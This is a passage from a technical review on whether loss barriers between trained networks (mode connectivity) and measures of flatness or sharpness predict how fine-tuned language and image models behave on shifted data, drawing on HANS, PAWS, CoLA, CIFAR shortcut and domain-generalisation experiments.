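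Juneja and colleagues describe models in the larger cluster as aware of syntax and those in the smaller one as treating sentences as unordered bags of words. Their evidence includes another part of HANS, which tests for the shortcut of assuming that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. Given the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran", a model using this shortcut wrongly accepts "The artist slept". Models that avoided such errors tended to be in the smaller cluster, which had the worse overlap accuracy. Juneja and colleagues argue that these models avoid the shortcut because they never learned to recognise grammatical units.

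The explanation is incomplete, because a pure word-overlap rule would also accept "The artist slept". The smaller cluster may have an advantage because individual words sometimes indicate the answer. For example, a model that ignored word order could still learn that "unless" counts against entailment. McCoy and colleagues found that the 100 models averaged 41% on examples like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", where the wrong conclusion is "The senators ran", but 0% on examples that join two clauses with "or".

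Juneja and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.08 between accuracy on the two parts of HANS across all 100 models. So although the two clusters have opposite strengths, one cannot predict a model's accuracy on one part from its accuracy on the other.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found a related difference inside the same networks. They took the ten models with the highest overlap accuracy and the ten with the lowest, joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and measured each hybrid's accuracy on MNLI. Hybrids of two models from the same group lost almost no accuracy. Hybrids across the groups lost considerable accuracy, but only if more than three quarters of their layers came from the model that supplied the early layers.

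This suggests that the groups differ mainly in the last few of BERT's 12 layers, since an earlier join keeps those layers together. The experiment needed only MNLI data once the groups were known, but Brown and colleagues had picked the groups by HANS score. The result therefore helps locate the difference, but it doesn't show that the method could have found the groups without those scores.

#### Duplicate questions

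The QQP result is weaker. The diagnostic set is PAWS, which contains question pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Can a cat outrun a dog?" and "Can a dog outrun a cat?" The smaller cluster's mean F1 was only 0.012 below the larger one's. This gap is 2.4 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so it is fairly consistent across seeds. But the best model in the smaller cluster was 0.6 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, so the clusters overlap.

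The test is also small, and both clusters do badly on it. According to *PAWS* (2019), the Quora part of the dataset has 677 pairs for development and testing, and 31.3% of all its pairs are true paraphrases. If the 677 pairs contain the same share, a model that marked every pair as a duplicate would get an F1 of about 0.48, higher than either cluster's, so it is hard to call either strategy successful on this evidence.

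#### Acceptable sentences

CoLA requires a model to accept sentences like "Betsy buttered the toast" and reject ones like "Betsy buttered at the toast". The OOD sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences. One of the 48 models was responsible for every substantial convexity gap, and the algorithm put it in its own cluster. Its ID score was almost the same as the others', but it had the best OOD score, 2.6 standard deviations above the mean of the rest.

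If connectivity had nothing to do with performance, the isolated model would have a 1 in 48 chance of being the best and a 1 in 24 chance of being either the best or the worst. Either outcome would have seemed to support a link. The result is suggestive, but it rests on one model. Juneja and colleagues also tried two training scripts and chose the one that produced more pronounced barriers. That was reasonable for studying barriers, but the experiment doesn't show how often isolated models appear under ordinary conditions.

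### The analysis that uses training loss alone

Appendix G of the paper repeats the MNLI analysis with convexity gaps measured on the training loss, so it needs no held-out examples. Neither version uses HANS to form the clusters.

The comparison uses Pearson's correlation $r$, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variance in one that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Juneja and colleagues report the following correlations with overlap accuracy:

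| Measure | Data used for the measure | Size of $r$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity gap | Training | 0.695 | 0.48 |
| Convexity gap | Validation | 0.674 | 0.45 |
| Area under the loss curve | Validation | 0.674 | 0.45 |
| Euclidean distance | None | 0.600 | 0.36 |
| Barrier height | Validation | 0.499 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness | Validation | 0.242 | 0.06 |

All the measures except sharpness go through the same clustering step. The area under the loss curve is measured from the curve's lowest point, so it depends on a hump's width as well as its height. Its correlation matches the convexity gap's, though its clusters are less distinct.

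Training loss did at least as well as validation loss. With 100 models, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.695 and 0.674 is negligible. The measure therefore belongs on the first rung of the ladder, where a predictor uses only the training loss at chosen weights. It explains nearly half of the variance in a kind of OOD accuracy that varies widely among models with almost equal MNLI scores.

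The evidence from the training loss, however, is limited to one set of 100 models and one diagnostic test. The appendix gives no corresponding results for QQP or CoLA, where the validation results were already less convincing. Juneja and colleagues also developed the convexity gap on the same models they used to compare it with barrier height, so its advantage might be smaller on other models.

This method also cannot score a model on its own, because each score depends on the gaps between that model and the other 99. It therefore needs many runs from the same starting point.

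### Sharpness, distance and ordinary accuracy

A barrier between two groups could simply mean that one group lies in narrow valleys, where any movement raises the loss. Juneja and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring each model's sharpness. They searched for the highest loss reachable by moving each trained weight $\theta_i$ by at most $10^{-5}(|\theta_i| + 1)$. The sharpness score was 100 times the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss.

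Sharpness had a correlation of only 0.242 with overlap accuracy, so differences in sharpness do not explain the clusters well. However, the comparison covers only one definition of sharpness at one box size. The cluster score also uses more information, since it draws on thousands of lines between models, while sharpness describes only a model's immediate surroundings.

#### Distance between weights

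Euclidean distance is a more serious rival. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between two sets of weights,

$$d(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{A,i} - \theta_{B,i})^2},$$

and computing it requires no data and no loss. Yet clustering by distance gave a correlation of 0.600 with overlap accuracy on HANS, not far below the convexity gap's 0.674. On PAWS, distance did considerably better. Juneja and colleagues report 0.852 for distance and 0.642 for the gap.

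These numbers don't show whether the barriers themselves are informative about strategy. Training may first move some runs in a different direction, changing both their behaviour and their position, and the barrier may appear because the models are far apart. Juneja and colleagues consider this possibility, suggesting that basins may force the models apart while the resulting distance determines the strategy.

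They also tested whether the gap is just another measure of distance. If it were, the two would be related in the same way for every pair of models. Instead, distance rose faster with barrier size for pairs within a cluster than for pairs from different clusters. The gap therefore contains some information that distance lacks, but this doesn't establish that the extra information is what predicts behaviour, and the PAWS result gives a reason to doubt it.

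Distances are the sensible first measure for sorting a batch of fine-tuned models, since computing them takes no training data and almost no time. The convexity gap is worth computing only if it predicts better than the distances do, and in these experiments it was modestly better on HANS and no better on PAWS.

#### Accuracy on familiar data

The clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy. Their mean MNLI accuracies are only half a percentage point apart, but this gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. The cluster score's correlation with MNLI accuracy was 0.737, higher than its correlation with overlap accuracy. One could therefore argue that barriers identify models that are slightly worse overall, and that their poor HANS results are a side effect.

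A rough check is possible because Juneja and colleagues also report how the test results correlate with each other. MNLI accuracy and overlap accuracy have a correlation of 0.49. Write $s$ for the cluster score, $h$ for overlap accuracy and $m$ for MNLI accuracy. The correlation between $s$ and $h$ among models with the same $m$ is then approximately

$$\frac{r_{sh} - r_{sm}r_{hm}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sm}^2)(1-r_{hm}^2)}} = \frac{0.674 - 0.737 \times 0.49}{\sqrt{(1-0.737^2)(1-0.49^2)}} \approx 0.53.$$

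Most of the association between cluster score and overlap accuracy remains among models with the same MNLI accuracy, so the score provides a good deal of information beyond what MNLI accuracy does. Once the cluster score is known, MNLI accuracy adds almost nothing, because it is nearly uncorrelated with overlap accuracy among models with the same score.

Juneja and colleagues also argue that a single scale from bad models to good ones cannot describe the results, because models with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do worse on the HANS examples that test grammatical units. They caution that they measured ID accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same validation set, which may exaggerate the link between the two.

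The objection is much stronger for QQP, where the cluster score correlated at 0.859 with ordinary F1 and only 0.642 with F1 on PAWS. The best model in the smaller cluster scored five standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on QQP itself. A threshold on ordinary F1 would probably reproduce nearly the same two groups without any interpolation. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to word order may not be the right description of how these clusters differ.

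### Different behaviour without a barrier

A barrier can also arise between models that behave identically. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged but moves it to another point on the loss surface. The loss may rise along the straight line between the two points. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* describes how researchers remove such barriers by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

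Juneja and colleagues applied a matching algorithm to the neurons within BERT's attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different words. The best match it found kept the neurons in their original order, presumably because the runs all started from the same pretrained weights. Neuron order therefore probably does not cause the barriers, although the algorithm could have missed a better arrangement.

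The opposite case is a bigger problem for forecasting. Juneja and colleagues looked for a curved path between a model that did well on HANS and one that did badly. They easily found one along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant but the HANS loss rose to a peak. On straight lines between the two groups, the MNLI loss peaked with no corresponding peak in the HANS loss.

The curved path is a real network's counterpart to the flat valley of the two-feature classifier. Loss on familiar data stays nearly constant along it, while behaviour on new data gets much worse. The two MNLI clusters are therefore separate only if we consider straight paths between them. The curved path joins them in one region of low loss, and a model in that region can still do poorly on HANS.

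Models within one cluster can also differ. On the line between two low-scoring models, the HANS loss was substantially lower towards the middle than at the points where training stopped, but accuracy didn't consistently improve. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. If mixing two models raises that probability from 1% to 20%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but the answer may still be wrong. The loss can therefore fall because the model is less confident in its errors, even if it makes just as many.

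### Finding out which cluster is better

Convexity gaps show which models resemble each other but not which generalise well, because the gap between two models is the same whichever comes first in the formula. Choosing the larger cluster would be a sensible rule if training found the better solution more often. The rule would have worked for overlap accuracy and, by a small margin, for PAWS, but on CoLA it would have rejected the best of the 48 models.

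Even on MNLI, the better cluster depends on the test. The 88 models are better at noticing that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The other 12 tend to be better at rejecting a hypothesis that is a grammatical unit of the premise but does not follow from it. Choosing a cluster therefore requires deciding which ability matters and obtaining labelled examples of it, though perhaps far fewer than evaluating every model would require. If overlap accuracy is roughly normally distributed within each MNLI cluster, a random model from the larger cluster scores higher than one from the smaller cluster about 96% of the time, so testing one model from each would usually identify the better cluster on that measure.

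Discarding the 12 models would help only modestly, raising the candidates' average overlap accuracy from 28% to 30%, while the best of the 100 scores 55%. Finding that model would still require testing the candidates individually or relying on the scores' imperfect ranking. The split also depends on the training method. Juneja and colleagues saw no clear clusters in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, or in BERT models whose classifier they had trained first.

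## Does the link between connectivity and behaviour hold for other models?

Convexity gaps, which measure the humps in the loss on the lines between models, split the BERT models into groups that behaved differently on HANS. Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining and a slightly different pretraining objective. The gaps between fine-tuned RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models formed no clear clusters. They also did significantly better on HANS. So a barrier of a given height may separate two strategies in one family of models without marking any recognisable difference in another.

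Fine-tuning normally puts a small classifier with random weights on top of BERT and trains everything together. Juneja and colleagues changed this by training the classifier alone first. With the rest of the network fixed, this first stage is a convex problem, so every run should reach the same classifier before the main training. The convexity gaps shrank dramatically and the clusters disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. But the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly, and one might expect a larger change if the barriers accounted for most of the variety in behaviour.

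Random classifier weights cannot be the only source of barriers. The 48 CoLA models apparently all started with the same classifier and differed only in the order of their training examples, yet a barrier still separated one of them from the others.

Longer pretraining does not reliably remove barriers either. *The Butterfly Effect* tests stability by copying a network, slightly changing the copy's weights, and training both on identical batches. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but their stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

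### Barriers that come from the order of the neurons

Some barriers have nothing to do with behaviour. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and the output

$$f(x) = \max(0, u_1 x) + \max(0, u_2 x).$$

With $(u_1, u_2) = (1, -1)$, the network computes the absolute value of $x$. Swapping the neurons gives $(-1, 1)$, which computes the same function. The midpoint between them is $(0, 0)$, where the output is zero for every input. If the training examples are $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, both with correct answer 1, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint.

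Researchers call this *permutation symmetry*. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million orderings, and nothing makes training runs with different random starting weights arrive at the same one. Activation matching, a common way to align two networks, runs both on the same inputs. One layer at a time, it pairs the neurons that respond most similarly and reorders one network to match the other. It does not check every ordering, so if a barrier remains, the search may just have missed an ordering that would remove it.

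Skipping alignment can be very misleading. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers that are all about 99% accurate on the same number-theory task and, by the paper's analysis, functionally equivalent. Without alignment, none of the 1,225 pairs was linearly connected. The lowest accuracy on the straight line between two models ranged from 82% for the best-connected pair to 11% for the worst. Neuron order is a less likely explanation for the BERT barriers, since matching found nothing to reorder in those models.

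In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged, as reordering does. The toy loss $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$ is zero at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but about 4.1 at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55). *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that such a barrier can grow without limit as the rescaling becomes more extreme. However, gradient-based training reaches only a tiny fraction of these rescaled solutions, so they matter less in practice than reorderings do.

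Transformers have further symmetries, specific to their components, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses them to reduce or even eliminate barriers that remain after reordering alone. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained small GPT-2 language models from scratch on five text collections. They aligned pairs of runs by reordering neurons and attention heads and rotating the models' internal coordinates, but barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 in validation loss remained. Nobody has shown whether those barriers separate models with different strategies or only reflect imperfect alignment.

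### An artificial shortcut in image classifiers

In the BERT study, researchers had to discover what distinguished the clusters, but in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) built the difference into their models. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the correct label, so that a network could classify an image by finding the box and ignoring the object. They trained some ResNet-18 image classifiers on images with boxes and others on images without.

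To find out what each model relied on, the researchers changed the test images in several ways: removing the box, moving it to a random position, or keeping it and replacing the photograph underneath. They call two models *mechanistically similar* if the same kinds of change leave both models' loss unaffected. Models trained with boxes got much worse when the box moved, while models trained without boxes did equally well wherever it was.

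A model that ignores the box also does well on images that contain it, so both kinds of model can have low loss on the boxed data. Lubana and colleagues found that accuracy nevertheless dropped along the straight line between them, even after activation matching. Curved paths without a barrier were easy to find. They used paths of the form

$$\theta(t) = \theta_{12} + (1-t)^2(\theta_1 - \theta_{12}) + t^2(\theta_2 - \theta_{12}),$$

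where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the trained models and $\theta_{12}$ is a third set of weights that bends the path. To find $\theta_{12}$, one repeatedly picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1, computes the loss at that point, and adjusts $\theta_{12}$ to reduce it. The ends stay fixed.

Models along the curve had low loss on the images used to fit it, but not on the altered images. Somewhere along the path the model has to switch from using the box to using the object, and the switch does not show up in the fitted loss. Similarly, the constant-loss curves between BERT models passed through models that did badly on HANS.

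The experiment's two kinds of model had different training data, whereas the 100 models in the BERT study had the same data and differed only in their seeds. Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that works, so repeated runs on boxed images might all rely on the box. The experiment shows that a barrier can separate two known strategies, but not that ordinary variation between seeds will produce both.

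### Does a barrier imply different mechanisms?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that the link holds for other models, provided no symmetry of the architecture can remove the loss barrier between two solutions. They prove this for a simplified dataset and a network with one hidden layer. There, two perfect solutions can be linearly connected only if corresponding neurons switch on for the same training examples. Two networks that use features of different complexity cannot meet this condition, however their neurons are reordered, so there must be a barrier between them.

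Their evidence from deeper networks comes from fine-tuning. They trained models on boxed images and then continued training them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the new model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the new model ignored the box. If all the original images had contained boxes, a barrier appeared at every learning rate, because the original model had learned nothing about the objects that the new one could reuse.

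They next tried to create a barrier deliberately. Their method fine-tunes on 2,500 images without boxes while pushing up the loss on the line back to the original model. A second term encourages the network to represent images of the same class alike with and without the box. These are the results when 60% of the original training images had boxes:

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with the box moved | Answers that follow the box when the photograph changes |
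|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| With both added terms | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| Without the barrier term | 75.8% | 69.3% | 24.4% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 remained without the barrier term. The term mattered much more on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, where removing it cut accuracy when the box was moved from 36.4% to 17.5%.

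The barrier term alone makes a model different, but not necessarily better. In one variant, the shortcut was a picture of clothing attached to each photograph. Without the second term, some models learned to avoid the label the clothing indicated. One set of these models scored 71.3% with no clothing picture but 20.1% when the picture indicated the correct label.

More recent language models offer indirect support for the conjecture. If barriers imply different mechanisms, then models with the same mechanism should have no barrier between them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests 18 models by training the same behaviour twice with different seeds and measuring performance along the line between the two trained versions. For five rule-following behaviours, the worst-performing point on the line kept a median of 98% of the gain from training. Moving the same distance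 in a random direction kept none of it. Training taught these behaviours directly, so the result doesn't test whether the two versions would also agree on unfamiliar inputs.

For practical forecasting, a barrier is at best a reason to suspect that models behave differently. Without alignment, that inference can be very wrong, as it was for the number-theory transformers, and the barriers between RoBERTa models did not correspond to any identifiable division in behaviour. The RoBERTa models may differ in some way that HANS does not test, but a barrier does not help anyone choose a model if its meaning is unknown.

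### Does the absence of a barrier imply the same mechanism?

This claim is more useful to someone who has a model that works well on new data and wants to know whether another will too, but it is also weaker. The two-feature classifier is a counterexample, and Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear models, where any two exact solutions are connected whatever features they use. They expect barriers mainly between mechanisms of different complexity, so a model that relies on one easy shortcut might connect to a model that relies on another equally easy one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, likewise concludes that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same mechanism.

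Connected models often behave alike, as in the fine-tuning experiments with small learning rates, but they can also differ on many answers when accuracy is nearly equal along the line between them. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which compares fine-tuning runs of a text encoder, reports that models from two seeds disagree on 8.3% of decisions, although accuracy drops by only 0.7 percentage points along the line. The midpoint disagrees with one end on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%, so behaviour changes gradually. An 8.3% disagreement need not mean that the two models use different strategies, since pairs of the BERT models disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI examples on average.

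### Searching the connected region for better models

Researchers have often found curved low-loss paths between models other than classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports them between independently trained generative models and between contrastive models, which learn to represent related inputs similarly. In the GPT-2 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, adding one bend to the aligned path reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. In a small network, however, a low-loss path may not exist. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case with two hidden neurons in which two common optimisers, AdamW and Muon, favour solutions that no zero-loss path connects.

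They also joined GPT-2 models trained with the two optimisers and tested the intermediate models on a different text collection. The loss there was always below the straight-line average of the two ends. This is encouraging, but an intermediate model can still be worse than the better end. For example, if the ends had losses of 4 and 5, a midpoint with a loss of 4.3 would be below the average of 4.5 but worse than the first model.

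*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that changes in curvature confine ordinary training to part of the low-loss region, even where no increase in loss blocks the way. Reaching a better model may therefore require a deliberate search.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity in Krylov Subspace for Domain Generalization*, designed one based on billiards. It starts from a trained model and sets a ceiling slightly above its training loss. The weights move in a straight line until they reach the ceiling, then bounce off like a ball off a cushion. If $p$ is the direction of travel and $n$ is the direction of steepest descent, scaled to length 1, the new direction is

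$$p' = p - 2(p \cdot n)\,n.$$

After 20 bounces, one chooses the best model found along the way.

They tested the method on DomainBed, a set of image-classification tasks whose test images differ in source or style from the training images. With a ViT-B/16 vision model, the method averaged 78.1% accuracy on the test images, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method. On VLCS, one of the five datasets, it reached 86.5%, compared with 82.9% for a popular method that seeks flat minima.

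But the training loss did not identify the better models. Li and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on held-out images from the training domains could differ by more than 10 points on the test domain. They concluded that choosing models by their accuracy on those held-out images "amounts to random guessing", so they selected models for their own method and every competitor using labelled images from the test domain. In terms of the ladder, the search explores the training loss surface, but selecting a model requires labelled target data.

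The training loss surface did give some information about the slope of the test loss. Li and colleagues combined the slope of the training loss with its curvature to define a small set of directions, and checked how well those directions could reproduce the slope of the test loss. With a ResNet-50 image classifier and ten directions, the cosine similarity was 0.76 on one part of VLCS (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.27 for random directions. On another part it was 0.34, barely above the 0.31 for random directions.

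## Do flat minima predict performance on shifted or adversarial data?

Sorting models by the barriers between them takes many training runs, but measuring sharpness takes only one model. A minimum is flat if its sharpness is low, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Most evidence suggests that flat minima do not do better on shifted data, although researchers have argued since the 1990s that they should do better on new data. When Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness in several collections of modern networks, it ranked the models poorly, and in some collections the flatter models made more errors. Flatness gives some protection against inputs that an attacker has altered, but usually not enough to stop the model's answer from changing.

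### Why a flat minimum might survive a shift

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and the training loss near its minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Suppose the data then shifts in a way that moves this curve sideways by a distance $d$ without changing its shape. The trained weight stays at 0, so the loss rises to $\tfrac{1}{2}ad^2$. With $d = 0.1$, the loss rises to 0.005 for a flat minimum with $a = 1$ and to 0.5 for a sharp one with $a = 100$.

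Real shifts need not work this way. In the two-feature classifier, the shift raised the loss at one of two equally flat solutions and left the loss at the other at zero. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Seeking Consistent Flat Minima for Better Domain Generalization via Refining Loss Landscapes* that the loss surfaces of different domains, such as photographs and sketches, can differ so much that a minimum which is flat on the training domains has a high loss on the test domain.

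We also assumed in the comparison that the shift moves both minima equally far. If we describe the same model by $v = w/10$, the loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a)v^2$, so the curvature is 100 times as large. But the shift moves the minimum by only $d/10$, and the loss still rises to $\tfrac{1}{2}ad^2$. We therefore can't use curvature to predict how much a shift will raise the loss unless we also know how far the minimum moves in the same units.

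### Average-case, worst-case and adaptive sharpness

There are two common ways to perturb the weights. One can move them at random and take the average rise in loss, or search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\rho$ its size. Each weight also has a scale $c_i$, which controls how far it may move relative to the others. *Average-case sharpness* is

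$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(\theta + \delta)\big] - L(\theta),$$

where each $\delta_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\rho c_i$. *Worst-case sharpness* is

$$S_{\text{max}} = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho c_i} L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta).$$

Another version of worst-case sharpness limits the total length of the scaled perturbation instead of the change to each weight. Researchers often compute sharpness on small batches of training examples and average the results.

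Plain sharpness sets every $c_i$ to 1, while *adaptive sharpness* sets $c_i = |\theta_i|$, so that large weights can move further than small ones.

Average-case and worst-case sharpness can rank two minima differently. For small perturbations at a minimum, plain average-case sharpness is $\rho^2/2$ times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Worst-case sharpness, with a limit on the perturbation's total length, is $\rho^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 10 in a single direction and 0 in all others, while a second has a curvature of 1 in 20 directions and 0 in the rest. The first is flatter on average because its eigenvalues sum to 10 rather than 20, but the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest eigenvalue is 1 rather than 10.

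### One function, many sharpness values

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and three co-authors objected that rescaling a network's weights can change its plain sharpness without changing any of its outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues restate this objection.

In the toy network with loss $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, the largest curvature at any minimum is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$.

| Weights | Output for input $x$ | Largest curvature | Largest rise when each weight moves by up to 10% |
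|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x$ | 4 | 0.044 |
| (10, 0.1) | $x$ | 200 | 0.044 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they do equally well on any shifted dataset, yet one is 50 times as sharp as the other. Adaptive sharpness, in the last column, is the same for both because the product $w_1w_2$ can rise to at most 1.21 in each case.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports the same effect in an image classifier whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1,990. Scaling the network up by a factor of two reduced the eigenvalue to 505, and scaling it down by two raised it to 7,936. Neither change affected the classifier's resistance to attack.

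Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's output scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the answers unchanged but makes the model more confident. If the model already classifies every training example correctly, both its loss and its sharpness fall towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute a normalised version, dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation. Scores of 2 and −2 and scores of 20 and −20 then both become 1 and −1.

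### A bound on the loss under shift

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the main theoretical argument that flatness helps on shifted data. It builds on an idea from *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), that a model is robust if it has similar losses on similar examples. The space of possible examples is divided into $K$ cells, and examples in the same cell count as similar. The model's robustness constant $\epsilon$ is the most by which its loss on any example can differ from its loss on a training example in the same cell.

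Zou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - p$,

$$L_{\text{target}} \le L_{\text{train}} + MD + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/p)}{n}}.$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss and $n$ is the number of training examples. $D$ is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the share of training examples and the share of target examples in each cell. If a shift moves examples only within their own cells, $D$ is zero. If it changes the shares in two cells from 50% and 50% to 60% and 40%, $D$ is 0.2.

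Because $\epsilon$ covers examples outside the training set, one cannot compute it directly from that set. Zou and colleagues replace it with an upper limit that depends on *relative sharpness*, $\kappa = \lVert\theta\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{r^2}{2}\left[\left(n' + O\!\left(\frac{d}{m}\right)\right)\kappa + \frac{4}{3}Br\right].$$

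In each cell, $r$ is an upper bound on the distance between the training example with the highest loss and a point where the loss is lowest. $B$ is an upper bound on how quickly the loss's curvature changes with the input. $n'$ is at most $n$, and the term in $d/m$ shrinks as the number of neurons $m$ grows relative to the number of inputs $d$. With everything else fixed, a flatter model has a smaller upper bound on $\epsilon$ and therefore on its target loss.

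The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and where only the output weights are trained. It also requires a convex loss and holds only with a certain probability over the random weights. The paper derives related results for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, and for a simple two-layer network. None of these results covers deep networks, whose performance people usually want to predict.

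One also can't compute the bound from training data alone, because $D$ requires a sample from the target distribution. In the two-feature classifier, if the familiar and shifted examples fall in different cells, $D$ is 2 and the bound is at least $2M$, twice the largest possible loss. The bound is correct for both solutions but doesn't help to choose between them.

The last term can also be very large. For one of the paper's experiments, which uses 500 training examples and 1,000 cells, the formula gives about $5M$ for this term alone at $p = 0.05$. Reducing it to $0.1M$ with the same number of cells would take about 1.25 million examples. Even a tight upper bound would not reliably rank models, because a model with a higher bound may still have the lower loss.

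#### The experiments behind the bound

In their ridge regression experiment, Zou and colleagues trained on 50 examples and then gradually rotated the true coefficient vector. A stronger penalty led to lower sharpness and a lower loss on the shifted data. But a simpler explanation is available. Suppose the true vector has length 1 and training finds $c$ times that vector. After a rotation by an angle $\varphi$, the expected squared error is

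$$1 + c^2 - 2c\cos\varphi.$$

At 180 degrees, the error is 4 for $c = 1$ but 2.25 for $c = ½$. The stronger penalty helps because predictions with the wrong sign add less error when they are smaller. With no rotation, the smaller coefficients give an error of 0.25 instead of 0, and they have the lower error only beyond about 41 degrees.

The other experiment used RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits rotated to six angles. The researchers trained small networks on five angles and tested them on the sixth, using four training methods and six seeds for each. They measured sharpness on the training data, and flatter models tended to be more accurate at the new angle. This is direct evidence that sharpness on the training data can predict accuracy on shifted data, although the researchers had to align the sharpness scales of the four methods before plotting them together. Anyone comparing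 models trained by different methods would need to know in advance how to make that adjustment.

### Training for flatness can help

Several training methods deliberately look for flat minima. The best known is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, it first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to

$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}.$$

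It computes the slope at $\theta'$, returns to $\theta$ and takes an ordinary downhill step using that slope. Another method, SWAD, averages the weights from many points along the training path.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SAM on detectors of synthetic speech in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection*. They trained seven kinds of model on English recordings and tested them on eight datasets, most of which had new languages, recording conditions or ways of faking a voice. SAM gave a lower average error than standard training in 47 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. One detector's error fell from 8.1% to 4.6% on recordings sent through telephone and internet channels. SAM was clearly worse in some other cases, and raised another detector's error from 30.3% to 37.0% on a dataset with English and Japanese speech.

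Flatness on the training domains may not be enough for good performance on shifted data. Li and colleagues designed a method that repeatedly holds out part of the training domains, measures how its loss surface differs from that of the rest, and adjusts the training labels to make the surfaces more alike. Across five image benchmarks, its average accuracy was 2.6% higher than SAM's with one architecture and 1.5% higher with another.

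These experiments change the training method and measure the effect, so their success doesn't imply that sharpness can rank models. SAM may help partly for reasons other than flatness. Even if flatness is the reason, models in a realistic collection also differ in learning rate, data augmentation and many other settings, and those differences may matter more.

Huang and colleagues compared sharpness with error across 24 systems. The Pearson correlation ranged from 0.13 on the dataset closest to the training data to 0.89 on recordings collected from the internet. However, they measured sharpness on the labelled test sets. The same detector was sharper on Japanese speech than on English, for example, because each dataset defines its own loss surface. Calculating sharpness this way requires the same labels as measuring the error directly, so it can help diagnose a failure but cannot predict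 one from training data.

### Measured flatness is a poor guide under shift

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness on training examples and compared it with error on several shifted test sets. They focused on adaptive worst-case sharpness, one of the most promising definitions in earlier work. The models in each comparison shared an architecture and training set, so they were points on the same loss surface.

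They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp models do too. The weak hypothesis would be enough for someone who only needs to pick one good model. Neither hypothesis held in any of their three main settings.

#### Vision transformers and CLIP

The first collection consisted of 56 vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to language models. Their training on ImageNet varied in data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and their ordinary test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The shifted tests used artistic renderings, sketches and photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

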